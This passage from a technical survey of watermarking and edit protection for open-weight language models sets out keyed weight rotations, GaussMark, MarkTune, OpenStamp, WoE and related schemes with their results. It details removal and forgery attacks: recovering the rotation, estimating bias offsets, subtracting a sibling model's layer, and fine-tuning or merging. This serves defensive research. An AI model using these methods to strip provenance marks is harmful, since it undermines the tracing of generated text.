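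Choi defines security through an "edit-forgery game". A challenger draws a model θ and a key k, publishes the transformed weights and sets an editing task. An editor with the key completes the task. An attacker without the key chooses an edit from a specified family, such as one factor per unit, within a fixed budget, and wins if the edited model reaches a required score. Choi measures protection by dividing the least effort the attacker needs by the key holder's effort, which can be counted in trained values, data or training steps. This ratio depends on the permitted family of edits, so a release that resists one editing method can offer no protection against another.

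The main theorem concerns a linear model, f(x) = BAx, with d hidden units. The developer publishes RA and BRᵀ, where R is a random rotation that may include a reflection. The desired edit changes the model to B(I + D)Ax, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix, whose entries off the diagonal are all zero. In the published model, this edit becomes M = RDRᵀ, which usually has nonzero entries everywhere. An attacker limited to diagonal edits can do no better than copy the diagonal of M. How close this comes to the desired edit depends on how much of M's size, measured as the sum of its squared entries, is on the diagonal.

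For the two-unit network, let D have the diagonal entries 1 and −1, and use the same rotation as before:

```
M = | -0.28  -0.96 |
    | -0.96   0.28 |
```

The squares of the diagonal entries add up to 0.157 and those of all four entries to 2, so the attacker captures 7.8% of the edit. If D is trace-free (its diagonal entries add up to zero), the theorem gives an average share of 2/(d + 2) over all rotations, which is 50% for two units.

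To prove it, call the diagonal entries of D s₁, …, s_d. The i-th diagonal entry of M is

Mᵢᵢ = Σₐ sₐRᵢₐ²

Each row of R is a random list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. For such a list, the average fourth power of one entry is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average product of two different squared entries is 1/(d(d + 2)). The average of Mᵢᵢ² is therefore

(3 Σₐ sₐ² + Σ_{a≠b} sₐs_b) / (d(d + 2)) = 2 Σₐ sₐ² / (d(d + 2))

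The second sum equals −Σₐ sₐ² because the entries of D add up to zero. The d diagonal entries add up to 2/(d + 2) times Σₐ sₐ², the total size of the edit. With d = 4,096, the attacker captures 2/4,098 of that total, or about 0.05%.

A rotation cannot hide a change that multiplies every hidden value by the same factor, so the trace-free condition excludes such changes. Many useful edits include a uniform part of this kind. If an edit switches off a tenth of the units, the uniform part makes up 10% of the edit's size, and the attacker captures at least that much. That need not give the attacker a tenth of the useful effect, because shrinking all the units by 10% does not switch any of them off.

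The theorem is harder to apply to real networks. In a layer with ReLU, the available symmetries are reordering and positive rescaling. A diagonal edit stays diagonal under both, so these symmetries would not reduce the attacker's capture. Attention heads do contain a suitable linear section, between the "value" matrix and the output matrix. With 128 dimensions per head, a common size, a secret rotation there would limit the average capture to 2/130, or 1.5%. Choi also considers edits confined to one block of units, such as a whole head, and estimates a capture of 1/H for H equal blocks. This estimate assumes a rotation that mixes the blocks, but mixing different heads generally changes what a transformer computes. Choi's calculations with random rotations agree with both formulas, but they use simplified linear models rather than a trained language model.

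Even where a rotation is available, it does not raise the rank of an edit. If the original edit is the product UVᵀ of two thin matrices, changing the basis on each side gives another product of two matrices of the same widths. An attacker can therefore use a dense low-rank edit, which may change any entry of the matrix, as long as its rank is high enough. If the desired edit rescales 16 of 4,096 units, the key holder needs 16 numbers and the attacker needs a rank-16 edit. The attacker's edit takes 8,192 times as many numbers, but it is no larger than the rank-16 offset in the first section's example. The attacker would have to train something close to a full matrix only if the desired edit changed most of the units separately.

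Choi also considers replacing the rotation with an invertible matrix S that stretches some directions much more than others. The developer publishes SA and BS⁻¹, which again compute the same function. The attacker can still represent the edit, but the same number of training steps is less effective. The attacker can make up for this by training for more steps, tuning better or rescaling the weights first.

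An attacker may also be able to recover the rotation. If the original A is public and its rows are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), then R = (RA)Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, which takes one calculation and no training. An attacker who has only a related model, such as an earlier public version, can search for the rotation that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Once the attacker has R, editing is no harder than it is for the key holder, so the developer would have to keep the original and closely related models private.

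## Random weight noise that marks generated text

The keyed changes in the previous section do not alter a model's output, so they cannot be detected in text from a leaked copy. An owner who wants to recognise the model's text has to change how the model generates it.

### Why a secret sampling rule fails

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and separate code then draws a token at random. Most text watermarks modify this code. In KGW, a common method, the code uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list", and raises the scores of those tokens. If far more than a quarter of the tokens in a text are green, the text probably came from the marked model.

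A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the sampling code, but people who download the weights choose their own. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that these users can avoid the watermark, with no loss of quality, by sampling from the unmodified probabilities. The owner could instead train the model to imitate watermarked text, but models learn watermarking rules imperfectly. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B on its own KGW-marked text. The chance that a marked text outscored an unmarked one in detection (the AUC) fell from 99% with the original rule to 84% with the trained model.

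Adding random noise to the weights avoids both problems. Ordinary sampling then produces marked text, and the owner knows exactly what the noise was.

### Noise on the output biases

A model's last layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of internal values plus a constant, the bias. For each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, Christ and colleagues add a random number Δᵢ to the bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The vector Δ of these numbers is also the key. Adding Δᵢ multiplies the token's softmax term, before normalization, by e to the power Δᵢ.

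Suppose four tokens are equally likely and their offsets are 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.5. Their probabilities become 38%, 28%, 19% and 14%. The average offset of a sampled token rises from zero to 0.14. When many tokens are about equally likely, this average is close to ε².

To test a text, the owner adds up the offsets of the distinct tokens in it. If the text is unrelated to the key and has T distinct tokens, the total has mean zero and standard deviation ε√T. For marked text the total can reach about ε²T, which is ε√T standard deviations above zero. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, that is five standard deviations. In practice the total for marked text is lower, because the offsets hardly affect the choice of token where the next token is almost certain.

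An owner with access to a suspect model's weights can run a stronger test. The owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect model's biases and takes the inner product of the difference with Δ (multiplying matching entries and adding the products). For an exact copy of the marked model, the inner product is about ε²n.

Christ and colleagues tested the text detector on stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens from OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. When ε was at least 0.5, the detector identified at least 80% of the marked responses that had 20 or more distinct tokens. A simpler detector that only counted tokens with positive offsets identified far fewer.

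### What removal costs an attacker who knows nothing

Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark takes a much larger change than adding it. Let v be the vector from the marked biases back to the original ones, and u the change an attacker makes to the marked biases. The weight detector's score after the attack is

|v|² − u·v

where |v| is the length of v. The first term is about ε²n, so the attacker needs u·v to be of similar size. If every direction of v looks equally likely to the attacker, u·v behaves like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation ε|u|. It rarely exceeds √(log n) standard deviations, so the attacker needs

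ε|u|√(log n) ≳ ε²n,  or  |u| ≳ εn/√(log n)

Adding the mark requires a change of length only about ε√n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the change needed to remove it is about 68 times as long, ignoring constant factors. Christ and colleagues measure quality loss by the distance from the original biases, so by that measure an attacker who removes the mark ruins the model.

The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs about the original biases, after seeing the marked ones, are centred on the marked ones with a spread of ε in every direction, so the attacker has no idea which biases look unusual. Even vague knowledge breaks this assumption. Suppose the attacker knows that the original biases were scattered around zero with standard deviation s. The best estimate of the originals is then the marked biases multiplied by s²/(s² + ε²). If s is half of ε, the attacker divides every bias by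 five. This removes 80% of the detector's expected score and improves the model by bringing the biases to less than half their previous distance from the originals.

Many open models have no bias in their output layer. Xue and colleagues note that Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library, defines the output layers of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral without one. The owner would have to add a bias, and an attacker who noticed the extra vector could recover the original model simply by deleting it.

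The offsets are also the same in every text, whereas KGW's green list changes with the preceding tokens. An attacker could therefore generate a lot of text and compare each token's frequency with its frequency in human writing or another model's output. If a token appears 100 times, the attacker can estimate its frequency to within about 10%, and an offset of 0.5 can raise that frequency by up to 65%. Natural differences between the two sources would make the estimated offsets less accurate. But the attacker does not need every offset, since subtracting estimates that are right on average still lowers the score. A forger could use the same estimates to add favoured words to a human text.

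The theorem about text is also limited to attackers who change the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the result to learn which biases to change, but they leave the proof to future work.

The experiments tested the attack that the theorem describes best, in which an uninformed attacker adds more random noise. On OPT-6.7B, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more when the added noise was the same size as the mark. With ε = 1 and noise twice that size, the detector still caught about half of the responses, but another language model rated their quality at zero out of 100, compared with 59.9 for unmarked text. These results support the geometry of the proof, but the experiments did not test an attacker who knows something about the original biases.

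### GaussMark and the gradient test

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, put the noise in a matrix inside the network. Such matrices exist in every language model, so there is no extra part to delete. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a matrix, and draw a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ for each weight in it. These numbers form the key, ξ.
2. Add ξ to the matrix, and generate text with the marked weights θ + ξ in the usual way.
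3. To test a text y, run the original model θ on it and compute the gradient g of log p(y), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. For each weight in the matrix, g contains the rate at which log p(y) rises as that weight increases.
4. Compute the score ψ = ξ·g / (σ|g|), and flag the text if ψ is above a threshold.

The product ξ·g estimates how much the noise raised the text's log-probability. The marked model tends to generate text that the noise made more likely, so the product tends to be positive for its text.

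For text that is independent of the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fixing the text also fixes the gradient g. If g = (3, 4), for example, then ξ·g = 3ξ₁ + 4ξ₂. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal, with mean 0 and variance 9σ² + 16σ² = 25σ². Its standard deviation is 5σ, and |g| is 5, so dividing by σ|g| gives a standard deviation of 1. The same calculation works for any gradient. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%, regardless of who wrote the text or how much its style differs from the model's.

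This guarantee is an average over random keys, but an owner uses one key for a long time. Texts with similar gradients get similar scores under the same key, so an unlucky key could flag one kind of writing more than 1% of the time. The owner can check for this by scoring texts known to be written by people. Independence also fails if someone else has the marked weights, since they can generate marked text and pass it off as the owner's.

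Detection needs the original weights as well as the key, so the owner has to keep both private. Xue and colleagues say that GaussMark also needs the user's prompt, because the formula uses the probability of a text given its prompt. But Block and colleagues found that the score changed little when they altered or removed the prompt.

### How strong the signal is

For small noise, the expected score of marked text is approximately √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the marked model q from the unmarked model p. D measures how much the noise changes the model, and is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over texts y that q generates.

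To derive this, start with a single token. To first order in ξ,

q(y) ≈ p(y)(1 + ξ·g)

The average of g over tokens from p is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average of ξ·g over tokens from q is therefore about E[(ξ·g)²], where E is the average over p. Expanding the divergence to second order gives D ≈ ½E[(ξ·g)²], so the average of ξ·g over tokens from q is about 2D. Both quantities add up from token to token, so the result also holds for a whole text.

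That leaves the denominator, σ|g|. For a given text, σ²|g|² is the mean square of ξ·g over random keys. With millions of noisy weights, a single key usually comes close to this average, so σ²|g|² ≈ 2D as long as |g| is similar for different texts. The expected score is then about

2D / √(2D) = √(2D)

This is a rough guide because the condition on |g| holds only loosely. Block and colleagues sampled 150 responses from each model across five prompts. They found that the longest gradient for a prompt could be many times as long as the shortest, though always less than 25 times as long for Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

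Suppose the marked model gives its own text a probability about 2% higher per token than the unmarked model does, so D grows by 0.02 with each token. After 200 tokens, D is 4 and the expected score is √8, or 2.83. If scores vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 1, 69% of marked texts pass the 1% threshold of 2.33. After 400 tokens, the expected score is 4 and 95% pass.

Detectability trades off against quality because, for a text of fixed length, doubling the noise doubles the score but quadruples the divergence. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) proves a matching bound in which the expected divergence grows at most in proportion to σ² times the number of noisy weights. However, Block and colleagues found that very large values of σ made detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer holds.

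### Quality and edited text

Block and colleagues marked one matrix, of between 25 and 58 million weights, in each of Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi3.5-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy went from 63.0% to 61.1% for Llama, from 42.9% to 43.2% for Mistral and from 84.2% to 85.5% for Phi, with standard errors of about 1 point. GPT-4o rated the marked version's answers better than the unmarked version's 45%, 50% and 49% of the time, respectively.

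These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Block and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the matrix and the noise level. Llama did get worse on a more sensitive measure. Its average negative log-probability per token of real news text rose from 2.171 to 2.233, which means it rated each token about 6% less likely on average. For the other two models, the drop was about 2%.

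Detection improved with text length in all three models, as the formula predicts. Phi was the hardest to mark because its extra training to follow instructions makes its next token more predictable, so the noise has less effect on which token it picks.

At a weak setting, KGW's detection rates were broadly similar to GaussMark's. A stronger setting raised detection rates, but GPT-4o chose the resulting text over unmarked text only 42% to 44% of the time. After Block and colleagues translated marked text into French and back, the AUC was between 72% and 80% for GaussMark, about the same for weak KGW, and 85% to 86% for strong KGW. Both KGW settings withstood random insertions, deletions and substitutions better than GaussMark, although such edits also spoil the text.

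GaussMark does not slow down generation. Zhao and colleagues ran both GaussMark and KGW on the same software with Qwen3-4B, and measured 3.37 seconds for 200 tokens with GaussMark and 3.71 seconds with KGW. Block and colleagues report that KGW was orders of magnitude slower, but they ran KGW on slower software than GaussMark.

Block and colleagues also tried adding no noise to the most important directions of the matrix. This "rank-reduced" version allowed more noise at the same quality, but edits to the text weakened the watermark more. For Mistral, they excluded 1,024 of 4,096 directions, so the noise can still have rank up to 3,072 and, despite the name, is not low-rank in this report's sense.

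An attacker who lacks the original weights cannot simply subtract the noise. Adding more random noise achieves little because, as with the output biases, a random change in millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to ξ. But the attacker may be able to find the marked matrix. In Zhao and colleagues' test of GaussMark on Qwen3-4B, the noise was about as large as the matrix's own weights, so adding it made the typical weight about 41% larger. That increase could stand out next to the corresponding matrices in neighbouring layers, and the attacker could then concentrate on retraining the marked matrix.

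### Training the mark to cost less

MarkTune starts from a GaussMark model with weaker noise and trains it to score higher on the detector. In each training step, the model generates eight continuations of each of 64 prompts. The detector scores them, and training makes those that scored above their prompt's average more likely. A second term in the objective rewards the model for predicting human-written web text well, which keeps its writing from deteriorating. The key and the detector stay the same, so the argument for the false positive rate still holds.

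Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 200-token continuations of news articles. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model assigns the text higher probability. SynthID, Google's sampling-time watermark, shows what a watermark can achieve when the owner controls the sampling code.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: true positive rate | Perplexity | Llama2-7B: true positive rate | Perplexity |
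|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 4.92 | – | 6.55 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |
| KGW, weak setting | 96.4% | 5.51 | 88.6% | 7.09 |
| SynthID | 98.6% | 5.05 | 99.4% | 6.73 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, MarkTune detects most of the texts that GaussMark misses, and its perplexity is slightly lower. On long answers to questions, MarkTune raised the true positive rate from GaussMark's 73.4% to 94.2% for Qwen and from 62.2% to 93.0% for Llama, though Llama's perplexity on this task was slightly higher with MarkTune (8.19) than with GaussMark (8.13).

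The gain was largest for paraphrased text. After a paraphrasing model had rewritten Qwen's output, the detector caught 85.2% of MarkTune texts and 43.8% of GaussMark texts. A stronger rewrite reduced these rates to 25.4% and 13.8%. Deleting a random fifth of the words instead gave detection rates of 48.4% and 36.6%. MarkTune text also remained easier to detect than GaussMark text when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the released weights, an attack covered in the next section.

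The improvement may look as if it breaks the trade-off, but √(2D) is a ceiling as well as an estimate. Suppose the scores of the unmarked model's texts follow a standard normal distribution. A standard inequality then says that, for any other model at divergence D and any positive number λ,

λ × (average score) ≤ D + λ²/2

Setting λ = √(2D) shows that the average score cannot exceed √(2D). GaussMark reaches this limit to first order, so further training can raise the score only by moving the model further from the original. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, raising detection from 78.8% to 96.4% requires raising the average score from about 3.1 to 4.1, so the divergence D must grow from about 4.9 to at least 8.5.

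MarkTune therefore changes the model more than GaussMark does, but in ways that reduce quality less. This is why the second term in its objective refers to human text and not to the original model. Zhao and colleagues also tried penalising divergence from the original model. At about GaussMark's perplexity, this version detected 79.6% of texts, almost the same as GaussMark's 78.8%. It reached 94.0% only at a perplexity of 5.46.

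The initial noise also affects the result. When Zhao and colleagues trained the unmarked Qwen model with the same settings, without first adding noise, it reached 95.2% detection but produced repetitive text with a perplexity of 6.21. Giving the human text ten times as much weight in training restored the quality but reduced detection to 81.2%.

The extra training took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 hours for Llama on four H200 graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation needed to train either model. The owner does the extra training once for each marked model.

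## Low-rank weight offsets that mark generated text

GaussMark's random noise favours some tokens, but nobody chooses which. OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues from the first section, adds a designed offset to a language model's last layer so that ordinary sampling produces a green-list watermark.

### Building green lists into a matrix

The simplest detector for a green-list watermark such as KGW counts the green tokens in a text. If each green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens has about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)T). For γ = 0.25 and 200 tokens, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

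KGW's code chooses each list by hashing the preceding tokens, which a matrix multiplication cannot do. OpenStamp chooses the list from the model's internal state h, the numbers that the last layer turns into token scores. The original last layer U computes the scores Uh. The released layer is U + ΔW, where

ΔW = GSP

P first projects the state. Bakshi and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs of internal states and sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. States from passages with similar meanings get similar projections, so a paraphrase should lead to mostly the same green lists as the original text.

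The matrix S is used to select among L lists, 254 in the main experiments. Bakshi and colleagues grouped the projected states into L clusters and fitted S to produce one number per cluster, ideally with the largest for the state's own cluster. Because S is a matrix, it can only produce a weighted mixture of the lists, not a single list.

G contains the lists, with a row for each token and a column for each list. The key determines which tokens are green in each column.

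Take a vocabulary of four words, two lists and a state with three numbers:

```
        list 1  list 2
cat   |   1       0   |
dog   |   0       1   |        SP = | 1   0   0.5 |
sun   |   1       1   |             | 0   1  -0.5 |
rain  |   0       0   |
```

For the state h = (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), SPh is (0.9, 0.1), so list 1 dominates. Multiplying by G raises the four scores by 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 and 0. If the four words were equally likely before, their probabilities become 34%, 15%, 37% and 14%. For the state (0.2, 0.8, −0.2), list 2 dominates, and "cat" and "dog" swap probabilities.

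The rows of ΔW for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, −0.5). The row for "sun" is their sum and the row for "rain" is zero, so the rank is two. In general, ΔWh is a weighted sum of the L columns of G, so the rank of ΔW cannot exceed L. The last layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or 131 million weights, while G and the product SP together have about 9 million.

### Detection by likelihood ratio

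To test a text, the owner runs it through the model once to get the internal states, then applies both versions of the last layer. The score is the average, over the tokens, of

log p_marked(token) − log p_original(token)

In the first toy context, "cat" scores 0.30, "dog" −0.50, "sun" 0.40 and "rain" −0.60. Words from the marked model score 0.09 on average, and words from the original score −0.10. The first average is the KL divergence of the marked model from the original, and the second is minus the divergence in the other direction, so the first is positive and the second negative whenever the two models differ. The owner can score the text without the prompt, because leaving it out changes the scores only slightly, near the start of the text.

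The likelihood ratio uses the whole mixture of lists. In one test, at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected all the marked texts, while a detector that counted green tokens on the dominant list detected 86%.

However, a given score does not correspond to a fixed false positive rate, because human text comes from neither model and how much its scores vary depends on its subject and style. GaussMark's score, which Zhao and colleagues also use for MarkTune, avoids this problem because it has the same distribution over random keys for every text written without the key. Bakshi and colleagues instead set their threshold using human-written continuations of the same 500 prompts. That threshold might flag more human-written contracts or poems than intended. Five hundred texts are also too few to measure the 0.1% false positive rate at which they report some results.

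Bakshi and colleagues leave statistical guarantees to future work. One solution would be to draw 999 new versions of G at random and score the text with each. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the real G has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest score. Like GaussMark's guarantee, this one would hold on average over keys.

### Why the original layer must stay private

OpenStamp changes only the last layer, so anyone who has the original weights U can remove the watermark by putting them back. Subtracting U from the released layer gives ΔW, which lets an attacker run the owner's detector and reword a human text until the detector flags it as watermarked. The original weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the two main test models, are already public, so marking these models now demonstrates the method but doesn't protect them. A developer would have to mark a new model before its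 first release. Some models use the same table to read tokens and to score them, and if the developer marks only the scoring copy, the other copy still contains U.

Forgery may matter less than removal, because anyone can produce harmful marked text by running an open model, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*.

A developer who keeps U private may have published an unmarked sibling, such as an earlier version of the model. Suppose the sibling's last layer is U + E, where E is the difference due to training. Subtracting this layer from the marked one leaves GSP − E. The low rank of GSP helps the attacker, because GSP responds to at most 254 of the 4,096 input directions. If E is spread evenly over all 4,096, only about 6% of its size (measured by squared entries) lies in those 254. Unless E is much larger than GSP, the watermark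 is then the strongest part of the difference, and the attacker can subtract the watermark from the marked layer.

If E is also concentrated in a few directions, the attacker may be unable to separate the two. But the attacker could use the sibling's whole last layer and train it briefly to fit the marked model's internal states.

Bakshi and colleagues tested neither attack. They did replace the last layer with random weights and retrain it alone, but after 800 million tokens the perplexity was still 351.7, compared with 15.1 for the marked model. An attacker with a sibling would start from much better weights. Better training settings might also help, since fitting one last layer to fixed internal states is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global. They also tried to reconstruct the clusters behind S using different data and random seeds, and the results agreed only moderately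 with the originals. The sibling attacks do not need S, however, because they work on ΔW as a whole.

### How well OpenStamp works

On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of 200-token texts at a perplexity of about 13.3. At a similar perplexity and a false positive rate of 1%, Christ and colleagues' method, which adds noise to the output biases, detected about 87%. GaussMark and distilled KGW, which trains a model to imitate KGW-marked output, detected 45% to 55%.

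Some of this advantage comes from the detector. When Bakshi and colleagues scored the other methods' texts with the likelihood ratio, detection of both bias noise and distilled KGW rose to 100% on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%. GaussMark's detection rate rose from 74% to 92% on Llama and from 35% to 57% on Mistral. They did not report a comparison of all the methods at equal perplexity with the same detector, which would show how much the green-list design contributes.

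OpenStamp's advantage is clearer for text that another language model has paraphrased. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Its last two columns show detection after further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

| Method | Paraphrased, Llama-2-7B | Paraphrased, Mistral-7B | Llama after Alpaca: news | Llama after Alpaca: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
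| OpenStamp | 90.7% | 79.1% | 100% | 69.9% |
| OpenStamp without P | 76.2% | 73.2% | – | – |
| Bias noise | 72.4% | 71.5% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled KGW | 60.2% | 59.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 55.0% | 40.9% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

Removing P lowers the score by 14.5 points on Llama and 5.9 on Mistral, so matching lists to meaning helps. The Alpaca results overstate how well OpenStamp and bias noise work, because the LoRA adapters in that test did not change the last layer, where both methods put their marks.

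The effect on quality depends on the measure. The marked Llama's accuracy on three standard benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's. In these benchmarks a model chooses between given answers, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of long texts. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and phi-4, and by 48% for the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B.

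Storing the weights at four or eight bits left detection at 100%, but fine-tuning on web text lowered it for all four methods. Bakshi and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on every layer, including the last, for up to 2,500 steps, and OpenStamp's detection remained the highest. In Shekhar and colleagues' independent test on shorter passages, described in the first section, most marked passages went undetected after 500 LoRA steps.

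A rank-16 update cannot cancel an offset of rank 254, since at least 238 directions remain. But it can weaken the directions that matter most for the average score. Changes to earlier layers also alter the states OpenStamp uses to choose its lists.

### What ordinary changes do to a text watermark

People who download open models often compress, merge or fine-tune them without any intention of removing a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark's ability to survive such changes durability, and found that no existing method had it. They tested Llama-2-7B with 100 texts per setting, so each figure could be off by up to about ten points. These are some of the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

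| Change after release | Distilled KGW | Bias noise | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights stored at 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Merged with the original, half each | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Merged, 70% original | 17% | 83% | 33% |
| Web text, 500 LoRA steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Web text, 500 steps on all weights | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Web text, 2,500 steps on all weights | 22% | 23% | 29% |
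| Mathematics, 2,500 steps on all weights | 55% | 51% | 66% |

Compression barely weakens the signal because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning on web text removes most of the signal. It also improves the model by one measure, since the perplexity of its text fell from 6.6 to 5.5 for distilled KGW and from 7.5 to 7.1 for GaussMark. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original weights. In a similar test by Bakshi and colleagues, 2,500 steps of fine-tuning used about 60 million tokens, or 0.003% of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama-2.

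Fine-tuning weakens a mark most in text similar to the training data. After training on mathematics, detection fell further on mathematical text than on the news passages in the table, so the table understates the loss.

### Merging

Merging averages the weights of two or more models to combine their abilities. GaussMark's expected score is proportional to the size of its noise, as the previous section showed, so averaging the marked model equally with the original should halve the score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 99% at a threshold of 1.645 implies a mean score of 3.97. Halving that mean gives a predicted detection rate of 63%, close to the measured 68%. Keeping 30% of the noise gives a predicted rate of 32%, and the measured rate is 33%.

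Bias noise does better partly because of the merging formula. Gloaguen and colleagues used SLERP, which interpolates between two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They set the angle to 90 degrees when one model has no output biases, as with the original model here, so an equal merge keeps 71% of the noise. Plain averaging would keep 50%.

Someone who has the unmarked original can simply use it instead of merging it with the marked model. A more realistic case is a merge of several models fine-tuned from the same marked release. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) tests such merges on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also compares merges with the original to two-stage merges of marked models that keep the same share of the marked weights. Merging with the original damaged the watermark more in 93% of settings,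 so it is usually a pessimistic test of durability.

Their own method aims to keep the mark detectable after merging. At each training step, they mix the current model with the original in random proportions and train the mixture to imitate KGW-marked output. With SLERP, this raised detection after merging by 25 points on average, and by up to 51, at a false positive rate of 1%. Before merging, detection and text quality were about the same as for ordinary distillation. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, while ordinary distillation took four hours on four, a third of the processor time.

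Fine-tuning still reduced detection, from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the fine-tuning domain and between 28% and 40% in other domains. Merging two fine-tuned models recovered part of the signal, making it stronger than in either model alone.

### Training marks to resist fine-tuning

Xue and colleagues try to make the watermark itself harder to remove by fine-tuning. In OpenMark, their method within the OpenMarkX platform, a small network uses the preceding ten words to select which tokens to favour. They train this network together with the language model, so the selection rule adapts to what the model can learn. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary text erases the watermark mainly through the tokens it disfavours. During training, they therefore find the weight change that such tokens would cause and make the model less sensitive to it.

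On LLaMA3-8B, OpenMark detected 92% of individual texts at a false positive rate of 1%, with a perplexity of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. After 1,500 steps of training on mathematics, it detected 17%, compared with 8% for the best of three distilled watermarks. After the marked model was merged in equal parts with the original, it detected 28%, compared with at most 14% for the distilled watermarks. At a false positive rate of 5%, detection was 37% against 23% after training and 57% against 34% after merging. Xue and colleagues, who developed OpenMark, ran these comparisons themselves.

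### Marking a few experts

A mark can also occupy very few weights. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) marks a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The owner secretly picks one expert in each of three late layers and trains rank-16 LoRA adapters on them to favour a fixed green list. The owner then merges the adapters into the weights.

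To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find the positions where a secret expert was active. The score compares H, the number of green tokens that follow those positions, with what the original model would produce:

Z = (H − Σμₜ) / √(Σμₜ(1 − μₜ))

Here μₜ is the original model's probability of a green token at position t. If μₜ = 0.25 at each of 100 positions, the expected number of green tokens is 25, and a text with 38 has Z = 3.

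This score's false positive rate also varies with the source of the text. A threshold set at 1% using only text from the unmarked OLMoE model flagged 4.7% of human text. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore calibrated a separate threshold on each of four kinds of unmarked text and used the highest. Across eight models, WoE then detected 92.5% of marked texts of about 300 tokens. Perplexity rose by 14.0% on average, and benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

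They fine-tuned two marked models with LoRA on web text for 1,000 steps:

| Method | OLMoE: before | After | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| GaussMark, adapted | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| Distilled KGW | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |

The method's own developers ran this test too, and they had to adapt GaussMark because these models have no single feed-forward matrix that processes every token. The attack may also have been short. If its batches were the same size as those used to embed the mark, its 1,000 steps covered about 4 million tokens, a fifteenth of the number in Bakshi and colleagues' longest run. However, most of the drop in WoE's detection came in the first 500 steps, and detection then levelled off.

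An attacker who knows the design can look for the secret experts, but three measurements of the weights and outputs failed to identify them. Switching off all the candidates, about a fifth of the experts in the later layers, removed the mark but lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 6.0 points and doubled the perplexity. An attacker with the original weights could find the three altered experts by comparing the two files.

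Paraphrasing reduced detection to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek. Training a version of Llama-3-8B without experts on the marked models' output reduced detection less. The new model learned the preference for green tokens from the text, and the owner's detector still flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of its output.

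## Low-rank adapters selected by a key in image generators

The text watermarks in the previous two sections show whether a passage came from a marked model. An image can carry a longer message, such as the ID number of the user who requested it. MOLM (Fares et al., ICLR 2026) writes such a number into each image by choosing which low-rank adapters run during generation.

### From a key to a set of adapters

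Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, works in two stages. A large network called the U-Net starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. It works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A smaller network, the decoder, then turns the finished latent into pixels.

MOLM keeps all the original weights fixed and adds adapters to L blocks of the decoder. Each of these blocks gets P adapters, and only one of them runs at a time:

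h_ℓ = F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + α·A_ℓ^(s_ℓ)(h_{ℓ−1})

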